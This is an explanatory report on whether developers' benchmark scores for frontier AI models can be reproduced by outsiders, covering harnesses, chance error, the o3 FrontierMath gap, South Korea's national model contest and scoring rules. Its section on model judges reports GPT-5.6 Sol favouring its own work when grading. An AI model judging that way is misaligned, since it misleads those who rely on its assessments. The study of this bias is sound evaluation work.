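# Independent replication of frontier AI capability claims, and whether the results hold across kinds of problems

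## What is a capability claim, and why should someone else check it?

A capability claim is a statement that a named AI model can do a certain kind of task. The companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make such claims at nearly every launch. They usually support them with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Often the developer picks the benchmarks, runs the model and publishes the result, which is called a first-party score. A score measured by anyone else is a third-party score. Outsiders who check a first-party score may fail to reproduce it, or may reproduce it but find that it does not support the claimed ability.

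### The parts of one score

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the model had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments, at about 5% of Fable's estimated cost per task. That lead depends on which versions of the models ran, on which tasks, in what software, with how much computation and under what marking rule, and a check can go wrong on any of these.

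Anyone checking a capability claim needs to test the same model version. The Fable run used a fallback model in place of the requested one on nine tasks, and the leaderboard excluded those tasks. An outsider who misses such a substitution has tested something other than Claude Fable 5.2. Variants that share a name cause a similar problem. OpenAI's Astra for Law scored higher than the general Astra model on a legal benchmark, so a law firm that gets a lower score with the general model has not refuted the Astra for Law result.

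Because of the exclusion, Astra's score also covers 122 tasks while Fable's covers only 113. The nine excluded tasks are 7.4% of the full set, so getting full marks instead of zero on them would change a score by 7.4 points, which is more than the lead. The real effect is probably much smaller, but only a comparison on the same 113 tasks would remove the doubt.

The harness is the software that runs the model during a test and sets its instructions, tools, memory and number of attempts. Two tests on the same benchmark can use different harnesses. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's result on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by up to 11%. An outsider with a simpler harness can therefore fail to reproduce the developer's score even when both measure correctly.

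The amount of computation a model uses depends partly on its reasoning effort, a setting for how long it thinks before it answers. OpenAI ran Astra at "xhigh" and compared it with Fable at its maximum. This probably didn't inflate Astra's score, since Astra also has a higher setting, but it may well have made Astra look better on cost. Someone checking a claim can also test a model at the wrong setting without noticing. When Epoch AI tested an open model, gpt-oss 120B, through an intermediary service, one hosting company never received the correct effort setting, and the model performed the same at all three levels.

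The scoring rule also affects the result. Astra's lead is on a measure that gives partial credit, and a rule that counted only finished assignments might rank the models differently. OpenAI reported another result from the same launch under a much stricter rule. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test of answering questions from real spreadsheets and reports, Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. A model with a 91% chance of success on each attempt, independent of the others, would get almost exactly that score, because 0.91 to the fifth power is 0.624. The same performance could therefore be described as 91% or 62%, and a checker who applied the wrong rule would report a large discrepancy that did not exist.

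The weakest step in a capability claim is the inference from a score to a general ability, and rerunning the test does not strengthen it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company also told reporters the model likely marked the onset of artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Neither test samples most economically valuable work. *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?* (서, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks into one Intelligence Index, gave GPT-6 Astra 61 points, the same as its predecessor. Critics took the tie as a sign that the index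 had missed real progress. It could equally mean that the progress was narrower than the announcement suggested, and reproducing all of these scores exactly would not settle the disagreement.

### Reproduction, replication, robustness

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) found that scientific disciplines use the terms "reproducibility" and "replicability" in different and sometimes contradictory ways. Its committee defined reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that address the same question but each gather their own data.

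This report uses the terms much as the committee does, with two differences. In a *reproduction*, another party runs the same model on the same test with the same setup to see whether it gets the same score. In a *replication*, another party tests the same claim with its own setup or new questions to see whether it reaches the same conclusion. The committee expected many reproductions to agree almost to the last bit, but language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a reproduced score can only be expected to match the original within chance error. This report also counts running the original questions through a new harness as replication, although the committee would have wanted new data.

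*Robustness* is how well performance holds up when something changes that should not matter to the ability claimed, such as the names of the variables in an algebra problem. Switching from algebra to software repair tests a different ability, since a person can be good at one and poor at the other, so a separate term is useful for performance across kinds of problems.

A *problem family* is a group of problems that share a form and can be solved by similar methods. In competition algebra, for example, a problem fits in a few lines, includes all the information needed, and has a single short answer. A small set of techniques (substitution, factoring, bounding) solves a large share of these problems. Repairing bugs in Python projects is another family, with almost none of those features. The bug report may be vague, and the fault may be in any of hundreds of files. The model has to search,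 edit and run code, and many different patches can pass the tests used to judge success.

A reader who saw only one of two test scores for the Korean model A.X K2 would badly misjudge the other. SK Telecom's model scored 97.1% on a test drawn from a US mathematics competition, a joint world best according to 세계일보's *LG·SKT·업스테이지 독파모 3파전…최종 2팀 2027년 초 선정*. It scored 35 out of 100 on the Artificial Analysis index, which gave 34% of its weight to multi-step tasks with tools and 24% each to coding and scientific reasoning, according to 세계일보's *AI 싸움은 체급 순이 아니었다… 독파모 성적표 뒤집힌 이유*. The two scores use different scales, so they do not prove that the model's mathematical skill failed to carry over to other kinds of problems.

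### How much of a score is chance

A score from a finite set of questions has a chance error, and its typical size is the standard error. For a share *p* of correct answers on *n* questions it is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, has 198 questions. If a model gets 85% of them right, the standard error of its score is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198) = 0.025, or about 2.5 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from 80% to 90%. Scores of 84% and 87% on this test are therefore too close to show that one model is better than the other. Halving the standard error would require four times as many questions.

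When Epoch AI tested gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and randomness settings, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much.

The formula treats the questions as a random draw from a larger pool of similar ones. That is appropriate for estimating how good a model is at graduate-level science, but it overstates the error for a reproduction on the same 198 questions, where only the model's answers vary. Evaluators reduce the error from varying answers by averaging over many runs (8 to 32 is usual for GPQA Diamond, according to Epoch AI), but more runs don't reduce the error from having only 198 questions.

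On the 122 tasks of Agents' Last Exam, the standard error of one model's score can be as large as 4.5 points, which happens when the model passes half the tasks. Partial credit makes the error smaller, and some of it cancels when two models attempt the same tasks. But without task-by-task results, nobody can tell whether a lead of 5.5 points is clearly larger than chance would produce.

### Why the check should come from outside

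Some wrong scores are honest mistakes. Test environments can break, and OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure trouble. Outside evaluators also make mistakes, perhaps more of them. According to Epoch AI, the biggest source of evaluation errors is bugs and instabilities in the services evaluators use to access models. These problems are worst for new models, when demand for results is high, so a third-party score from launch week is not necessarily more accurate than the developer's. A second evaluator still helps catch honest errors because it is unlikely to make the same mistake as the first.

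Commercial interest can make a claim misleading even when every number is accurate. In November 2026 LG AI Research published scores for its K-EXAONE 2.5 that put it one or two points ahead of a DeepSeek model on three of four tests. 이 (2026) pointed out in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* that LG had measured the scores itself, compared its model with DeepSeek's lighter model rather than its best, and given no Korean-language results. An outside evaluator has less reason to choose that rival or leave out Korean-language results, but may still have an interest in pleasing AI companies. The evaluation nonprofit METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

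The third reason is that the product on sale may differ from the one tested. Several companies often host the same open model, and Epoch AI found that scores varied with the host for every model it tried. Some hosts cut answers off at a shorter length than they advertised. Even an accurate, honestly reported score from the developer describes its own configuration, which customers may never get to use.

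Buyers have a stake in whether these claims are accurate. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave GPT-6.2 Sol a score of 57, the same as the older GPT-6 Astra, though Sol costs about 15% as much per task. A company that switches to Sol because of that score can cut most of its bill, but it gets a worse tool if Astra is better at the company's own work. Investors use scores to judge which developer is ahead, and they usually have even less ability to test the models. Governments use scores to decide who gets money and computing power.

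For those who set safety thresholds, the more serious error is understating a model's capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the evaluations behind its judgements of "High" and "Critical" capability in biology and of "Critical" capability in cybersecurity. If evaluators put too little effort into bringing out the model's best performance (known as elicitation), the score will be too low and the developer may apply safeguards that are too weak. Outside checks therefore have to look for understatement as well as exaggeration.

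### South Korea's national models

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT has been running a contest since 2025 to choose the teams that will build the country's own large AI models with state-supplied processors. Four teams entered the second round in August 2026. For that round, the ministry commissioned Artificial Analysis to test all four models rather than rely on the teams' own numbers (서, 2026, *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*). The resulting index score counted for 25 of 100 points. A benchmark from the NIA, a state agency, counted for 15, a panel of ten experts for 35, and ratings by 49 professional users and 185 members of the public for 25.

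Motif Technologies, a startup that had joined late, came first on the index by ten points. The ministry then eliminated it. 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, gave the full results:

| Team | Index score | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
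| LG AI Research | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

The conversion explains much of the reversal. Motif's 12-point lead over SK Telecom on the index was worth only 3.1 points in the contest, while SK Telecom outscored Motif by 0.7 points on the NIA benchmark, 2.2 with the experts and 5.0 with the users. In The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026), vice minister Ryu Je-myung explained the result by saying that Motif had outstanding technology but did less well on usability and applicability. Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores and criteria (Lee, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, 2026). The ministry published the scores and said that no team had objected to the method beforehand. By November the other three teams were preparing for a final round in February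 2027.

Having a third party run the test did not establish how the models had achieved their scores. According to industry sources in 서 (2026), *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토*, a US data company, AfterQuery, had offered contestants training material that could raise results on particular benchmarks. The ministry replied that Artificial Analysis had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting. One industry source objected that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers, never its training data. That objection is sound, but it is not evidence that any team accepted the offer.

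The index was also not especially well suited to the purpose. SBS's *독파모 글로벌 평가 '이변'…모티프·업스테이지 1·2위* noted that it contained no Korean-language tests, and its contents change from version to version. A.X K2's score fell from 35 points in August to 9 on 2 December, after Artificial Analysis moved from version 4.1.1 to 5.0.2. User ratings have a related weakness, since they depend on the interface and tools around a model as well as on the model. In 서 (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, one industry executive proposed recording exactly which model version and system the panel tried in the final round, so that someone can test it again.

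The South Korean government has since claimed that "AI for Everyone", a public service due on 15 December 2026, performs at 90% of the level of foreign paid services. An industry source in IT之家's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能* asked which foreign models the government had compared, what measures and method it had used, and how much of the tested service ran on foreign models. Outsiders can't rerun the test until the government answers these questions.

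## How often do outsiders get the developer's score?

Most published scores have no outside score to compare them with, so nobody knows whether an outsider would get the same result. When an outside score exists, it tends to be lower than the developer's. The size of the gap depends on the benchmark and on how closely the outsider's setup matches the developer's.

### How rarely there are two scores

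The broadest count is in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. These results cover 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark. For 98.2% of these pairs, only one party had reported a score. Both the developer and an outsider had reported one for 180 pairs, about one in 280.

Many of the single scores behind the 98.2% come from outsiders who run large leaderboards, so the figure is not the share of developers' claims that nobody has checked. Scores that only the developer has reported are most common on agentic benchmarks, where a model uses tools to work through a task in many steps. Their share is 15.1% there, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The lack of outside scores on agentic benchmarks is a problem because tests such as Agents' Last Exam now feature heavily in launch announcements.

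An outsider who wants to rerun a developer's test also needs to know the settings. Reuel and colleagues checked for a minimal set: the temperature (how randomly the model picks its words), the maximum output length and, for agentic tests, a few extras such as limits on the run. At least one was missing in 96.5% of cases. In the 180 pairs with both kinds of score, outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers' entries contained none, so the developers' tests were harder to rerun. The zero is probably partly due to how the database collects results, since it could easily miss a temperature given in a footnote of a launch report.

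The same paper compared 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same measure, and 94 of them (52%) contained scores that differed by more than its 5% threshold. Over a broader set of pairs, the share was 7.2%. Neither number is a good estimate of how often a developer's score fails to reproduce, because some of the disagreements are between two outsiders and the threshold makes no allowance for chance.

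Models with open weights should be the easiest to check, because anyone can download and run them. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on such models, drawn from 64 eligible reports dating from 2020 to 2026. Only eight included any evaluation by a third party. In 22, the developers copied some or all of the rival models' scores from other reports, and in eight they reran the rival models under one setup. Copying can make a score look better supported than it is, because a number that appears in five reports may come from a single run by the model's own developer.

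Two language models did the coding for this study, and a third settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that each quotation existed, but no human checked the coding. The two coders agreed fairly well on these items, so the counts are probably about right. The counts describe what a reader has on launch day, and outsiders may test a model later. The sample also leaves out models whose documentation links to no paper, which Türkoğlu considers the least documented.

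The developer's own number can also change. Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The announcement listed one of the scores for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 as 87.8% at 2:23 p.m., 78% by 5:17 p.m. and 83% the next day, so anyone checking that score would have had to specify which version they used. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was 98.6% in a draft for journalists and 99.99% on the live page. OpenAI said that it always verifies results before publication and that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal. It added that the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the test, had independently measured 99.9%, which is close to the published score, though with a particularly powerful setup.

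### Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond

The most careful comparison is on GPQA Diamond, the 198-question science test. Epoch AI took the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared its own score for that model with the published one. Mistral had published no GPQA score for its model, so Epoch AI used a third party's score that Mistral had endorsed. The table covers only the other seven developers, because a third party's score can't be used to check whether a developer reports accurately.

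| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) | Epoch AI's standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
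| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 |

The last column is the result of a z-test, which divides the difference between the two scores by the standard error:

z = (developer's score − Epoch AI's score) / standard error.

None of these z values is close to 1.96 or −1.96, the usual thresholds for statistical significance. Epoch AI concluded that most developers' scores align closely with its own and that systematic overestimation seems to be rare. It also found no evidence that developers had inflated their scores by taking the majority answer from many attempts.

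I think the first half of that conclusion is sound, but the second half is stronger than the test can support. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, a developer's score would have to be about 4 to 6 points too high before the test flagged it. If a developer added 3 points to a model's true score and the standard error was 2.7, the test would miss it about four times in five. We'd expect seven insignificant results if developers reported accurately, but we could easily get them if every developer exaggerated slightly.

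Across the models, the developers' scores average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, and six of the seven are higher. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that average is about 1.0, and the 95% interval runs from roughly −1 to +3 points. The results are therefore consistent with no exaggeration, but also with one large enough to matter when two models have similar scores.

Even this interval is probably too wide, because both parties used the same 198 questions and the standard errors don't account for that. The differences in the table vary much less than the standard errors would suggest, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. That spread gives a standard error of 1.0/√7, or about 0.4, for the average and a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.1 points, which excludes zero.

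So the developers' scores are probably higher than Epoch AI's, by about one percentage point, or two questions out of 198. The evidence is limited to seven models, and it doesn't show whose scores are wrong. A poorly suited prompt, or answers lost to connection failures, would lower all of Epoch AI's scores, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its analysis wouldn't capture a systematic bias in its own method. But a gap this small would rarely change anyone's decision.

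The larger limitation is that the comparison covers only one model per developer, none released after 2025, on a single test that is unusually easy to rerun. GPQA Diamond is multiple-choice, so models don't have to edit files or take a long series of actions, where a different harness could affect the score.

### A larger study with a larger gap

*Close, But How Close?* (2026) reports an average gap more than four times as large. Sam Donahue carried out the project as a fellow of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR). He matched developers' published scores with independent scores for the same model on the same benchmark. In March 2026 he had 194 pairs on 15 benchmarks, and the developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% interval 3.51 to 6.55).

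Donahue found no significant difference between US and Chinese developers in the size of the gap. That counts against the idea that Chinese companies' scores are uniquely untrustworthy, but it doesn't show that the two groups are equally accurate, for the same reason that Epoch AI's test doesn't show equality.

SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that the developers' scores came mainly from LLM Stats, a site that collects them from papers and announcements, while most of the independent scores came from Artificial Analysis. Sources use different names for the same model, so a language model matched the scores into pairs. Each pair then received a grade of gold if the model, benchmark and test method all matched, silver if one of these was uncertain, or bronze if the methods were known to differ.

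A bronze pair can't show that either score is wrong, since each may be correct for its own method. The average over the gold pairs would be the best available estimate of how often developers overstate their scores, but the project's website doesn't give it.

Other reasons for caution are that the study doesn't appear to have a peer-reviewed version and that its web pages give different p-values for the comparison of US and Chinese developers. The home page gives p = 0.29, while Donahue (2026), in *About This Project*, gives p = 0.13. Neither is significant, so the conclusion holds, but the same test on the same data can't produce both values. The project's own audit also found 27 methodological problems, including arbitrary thresholds for deciding which pairs were outliers.

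SPAR's oddest inconsistency is about the size of the gap. Its example of a matched pair is MiMo-V2-Flash on GPQA Diamond, for which the developer reported 83.7% and Artificial Analysis reported 83.5%. SPAR calls this 0.2-point difference typical of the average bias, which it gives as 5.0 points.

This may just be a careless sentence, but 0.2 could also be fairly typical of the pairs even though the average is 5.0. If the 194 pairs were independent, the width of the reported interval would imply a standard deviation of about 11 points across pairs. The home page also says that the gaps are skewed towards overstatement. In a distribution like that, many pairs could nearly agree while a minority with gaps of 10 or 20 points raises the average. If so, the important question is whether those large gaps came from exaggeration, different test methods, or the software wrongly matching two versions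 of a model.

### How both results can be right

Epoch AI and SPAR measured different things. Epoch AI compared scores on one simple test, where two competent evaluators have few ways to get different scores. SPAR averaged over 15 benchmarks and allowed the test methods to differ.

As a hypothetical example, if half of SPAR's pairs had matching methods and showed the one-point gap from Epoch AI's table, the other half would need an average gap of 9 points to bring the overall average to 5. The effect of the harness on GPT-5's software-repair score suggests that differences in test setup can produce gaps that large. These differences would also tend to favour the developer, which can choose settings that suit its model and has some freedom over which results to publish.

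I suspect the one-point figure is closer to how much developers misreport what they measured, at least on simple tests. The five-point figure is more useful to someone reading a launch announcement who wants to predict the score on an independent leaderboard, though I wouldn't put much weight on its exact size. An average is also a poor guide to the worst cases, the best known of which involved a 15-point gap.

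### o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, about four months before releasing it. One of the main results was on FrontierMath, a benchmark built by Epoch AI. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in a livestream that every model available at the time scored below 2%, and that o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings" (with a lot of computation per problem). His remarks are taken from a TechCrunch report reposted by BusinessGhana.

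The next month, critics questioned the test itself. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, as Fortune (2025) reported, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it hadn't known. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a holdout set. Epoch AI was still finalising that set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. OpenAI had also run the model itself, and no outsider could repeat the run when the company announced its score.

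OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. On 18 April, Epoch AI published its own result of around 10% (date from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*).

Epoch AI's result matched the lower of two scores that OpenAI had reported in December, but the headlines were about the higher one. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, pointed out that OpenAI had announced two very different scores for both o3 and the smaller o3-mini, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. He didn't know what the higher scores meant and was "pretty sure" that the public had no way to get that performance out of the model.

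Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says the gap may exist because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, more computation, or a different set of problems. OpenAI's set was an early version with 180 problems, and Epoch AI's had 290. Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's runs, so it could only guess at the cause.

The change of problems probably can't account for the whole gap. If the larger set contained all 180 of the earlier problems, a model that solved a quarter of those (45) and none of the added ones would score 15.5%. Epoch AI's result was clearly below that.

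More computation is a more likely explanation, since Chen had said at the time that the score depended on it. Epoch AI's test also limited computation fairly tightly. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold, to 1,000,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per problem, because models were increasingly exceeding the old one. The limit for o3 was therefore probably about 100,000 tokens. Another possibility on Glazer's list, taking a majority vote over many attempts, would also use more computation.

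A fourth explanation is that Epoch AI had tested a different model. According to a report carried by BusinessGhana, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released o3 for speed, cost and real-world use, so its benchmark results might differ from December's. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version, said every released version of o3 used less computation than that one.

I doubt that the change of model explains the whole gap, because o3-mini showed a similar one when it was already public. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* gives o3-mini's scores at high reasoning effort as 20% with eight tries per problem and 32% with a Python tool. Epoch AI got 11% for the same model and setting, according to Glazer. Epoch AI's published method also lets models run Python, so access to the tool alone doesn't explain the difference. The remaining possible causes are the harness,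 the amount of computation and the problem set, and nobody outside OpenAI could separate their effects.

OpenAI's access to the answers is a separate concern, since it could in principle have raised the score. Epoch AI later checked for this directly with another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on the main set, the model solved 52% of the problems that weren't held out from OpenAI and 42% of those that were. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems that weren't held out and 55% of those that were. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about GPT-5.4 Pro, but it can't settle whether access raised o3's score.

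Both o3 scores now look less reliable. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

### The new label for o3's ARC-AGI-1 scores

The o3 launch also included a result that an outsider had measured. ARC Prize tested o3 on 100 semi-private visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark that most people find easy. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives scores of 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The second run used about 172 times as much computation, and ARC Prize puts its cost at $4,560 per puzzle.

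In April 2025, ARC Prize tested the released o3 on the same semi-private set. It scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. The medium run returned answers to 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. Correct answers to those seven would have raised the score to at most 60%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) renames the December model "o3-preview" and lists how it differed from the released o3, based on what OpenAI had told ARC Prize. The released o3 was a different model that could also process images, had less computation available and was trained further for chat and product use. OpenAI had included 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles in the preview's training data but hadn't trained the released model directly on the test.

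The December scores therefore came from a third party, and as far as anyone knows they were accurate. But customers could learn little from them about the version of o3 available four months later.

ARC Prize came closest to a rerun at full strength when it tried to test the released o3 at high reasoning effort. The model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, which looks close to the preview's scores. But the answers that came back first tended to be for easier puzzles, so ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard and warned others not to report it as a score.

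## Why does the same model score differently on the same test?

To test a model, an evaluator wraps each question in a prompt, sends it to a company that hosts the model, finds the answer in the reply and marks it. Tasks with many steps also need a harness and a computer environment where the model can work. Changing any part of this setup can change the score. The difference is usually a few points on a multiple-choice test, but it can be tens of points on long tasks, enough to reverse a comparison between two models.

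### One multiple-choice question

The questions and answer options in GPQA Diamond are the same everywhere, but the instructions around them and the model's settings vary. Epoch AI compared several public programs that run the test. One, from the research group EleutherAI, includes an instruction to think step by step and by default sets the temperature to 0, so the model always picks its most likely next word. A program from OpenAI includes an instruction to finish with a line such as "Answer: B" and sets the temperature to 0.5. A second OpenAI program sets it to 1.0 and leaves out the instruction to think step by step.

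These differences seem to matter little for current models, since chance could explain why Epoch AI's scores for gpt-oss ranged from 74% to 80%. A large effect is therefore unlikely on this test, though an effect of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed.

The company hosting the model can matter more. Epoch AI tested five open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, with four runs per host and everything else kept the same. Many causes of the score differences were unrelated to the models' knowledge of science. Some hosts refused requests because too many had arrived at once, while others sent back empty replies or stopped partway through an answer.

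Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong. Under that rule, a model that would otherwise score 80% gets 76% if one request in twenty keeps failing. Part of the score difference between hosts therefore comes from how reliably they handle requests. For its public leaderboard, Epoch AI normally resolves all such errors before it reports a score.

Length limits are harder to work around. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA Diamond, and several hosts don't allow that many. Epoch AI dropped those hosts from the experiment, but an evaluator who didn't notice the limit would lose the longest answers, which are probably to the hardest questions. The developer's own hosting service would avoid many of these problems, but Epoch AI says these services often have weaker data-security guarantees, so an evaluator with secret questions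 may not want to use them.

### Finding the answer in the reply

Software has to work out which answer a model gave in its reply, and leaderboards seldom include the rule it uses. *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* (Cao, Gang and Veluri, 2026) tests how much that rule can matter on FLARE, a collection of financial tests for language models.

FLARE's usual rule checks a list of permitted answers in a fixed order and accepts the first one on the list that appears anywhere in the reply. FLARE's code was adapted from EleutherAI's program, which instead accepts whichever permitted answer appears earliest in the reply. If a model asked to label a sentence from the financial news replies "neutral rather than positive", FLARE's rule records "positive", because that comes first in its list, while EleutherAI's records "neutral".

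FLARE's and EleutherAI's scoring rules gave accuracies that differed by up to 42 percentage points on identical replies. Always guessing the most common label on the news test would score 59.5%. EuroLLM-9B, a small model, scored 37.1% under FLARE's rule and 62.3% under EleutherAI's, so whether it appears to beat guessing depends on the rule. The same was true of three of the other six models. EleutherAI's rule was harsher on a small DeepSeek model, which scored 12.3% under it and 37.4% under FLARE's.

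A model's score can depend on how the test's code handles replies that contain no answer. On a test of judging credit applicants, none of one model's 200 replies contained a permitted answer. FLARE's usual rule would score that as 0%. But the code for this test fills in "good" when it finds no answer, and "good" is correct for 66% of the applicants, so the model gets 66%.

The opposite error occurs on a test about news headlines, where only a reply of exactly "Yes" counts as a yes. Some models wrote "Yes" twice, with blank lines in between, and the software recorded a no. Cao and colleagues looked at 34 published scores on this test and found that nine matched, to four decimal places, the score a model would get if it never replied with exactly "Yes". They reran five of those nine models, and none ever gave that reply. The nine scores therefore probably measure very little of what the models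 know about finance.

Errors this large may not affect frontier models. The experiments used open models with at most 14 billion parameters and cut off their replies at 128 tokens or fewer. In the published list, GPT-4 and Gemini both did better than guessing. Stronger models are much better at answering in the requested form, so misreadings are probably rare for them. But even rare misreadings can matter when scores are close. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and GPT-5.6 Sol at 94.6%, a difference of about three questions.

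### When another model does the marking

Software can't mark a research report the way it marks a multiple-choice answer, so many tests of open-ended work use a language model as the judge. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the judge is also one of the models being tested. They took the opening messages of 178 real sessions on a platform for scientific work and gave each one to nine models. Three judge models then scored every result out of 10. The judges weren't shown which model had done the work, although they might have recognised its style.

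GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 were both judges and contestants. The third judge, Qwen3.8 Max, wasn't competing. These are the average scores that the judges gave to the top two models:

| Judge | Score for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score for Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 6.40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8.01 | 8.15 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 8.20 | 8.29 |
| Average | 8.04 | 7.61 |

Sol has the highest average only when the panel includes its own scores. Without them, Opus 5 leads by about 0.1 points, which is probably too little to distinguish from chance.

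Sol was the strictest judge overall, so a low score for Opus 5 isn't enough to show favouritism. Brueckner and colleagues removed the effect of strictness by calculating

self-preference = (judge's score for itself − judge's average score for the other models) − (the same difference in the other judges' scores).

The result was +0.83 for Sol and +0.11 for Grok 4.5. Sol scored its own work about 0.2 points lower than the other judges did, but it scored the other eight models' work about 1.0 point lower on average.

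This could mean that Sol recognises and prefers its own style, or that it gives more weight than the other judges do to some quality its own work has. Sol ranked a related OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, second, while the other two judges ranked it fourth, which fits both explanations. No human scored any of the work, so the study can't show which judge is closest to an expert's opinion. Either way, a developer that uses its own model as the judge may get a flattering result without intending to.

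This kind of test is more reliable for ranking models than for showing whether their work is good enough to use. All three judges put the nine models in nearly the same order, but they disagreed about how many had reached a score of 8, which was supposed to mean that a scientist would accept the work with minor edits. Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.8 Max each scored two models that high, and Sol scored none that high.

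### Harnesses for software repair

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a bug report and the code of a real Python project. The model reads and changes the files through a harness, and harnesses work very differently. One harness, SWE-agent, gives the model a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time and an editing tool that checks for errors. Another, Agentless, takes the model through a much more rigid procedure.

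Early in 2025, the researcher Alejandro Cuadron tested OpenAI's o1 on this benchmark and got a score of about 30%, as reported in The Decoder's *New o1 benchmark raises more questions about AI benchmarking in general*. OpenAI had claimed 48.9%. OpenAI had used Agentless, while Cuadron used OpenHands, which leaves more of the decisions to the model. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, give similar comparisons for three other models:

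| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | about 30% (OpenHands) | 48.9% (Agentless) | about 19 |
| GPT-4o | 23% (SWE-agent) | 33.2% (Agentless) | 10.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 70.2% (custom harness) | 7.9 |
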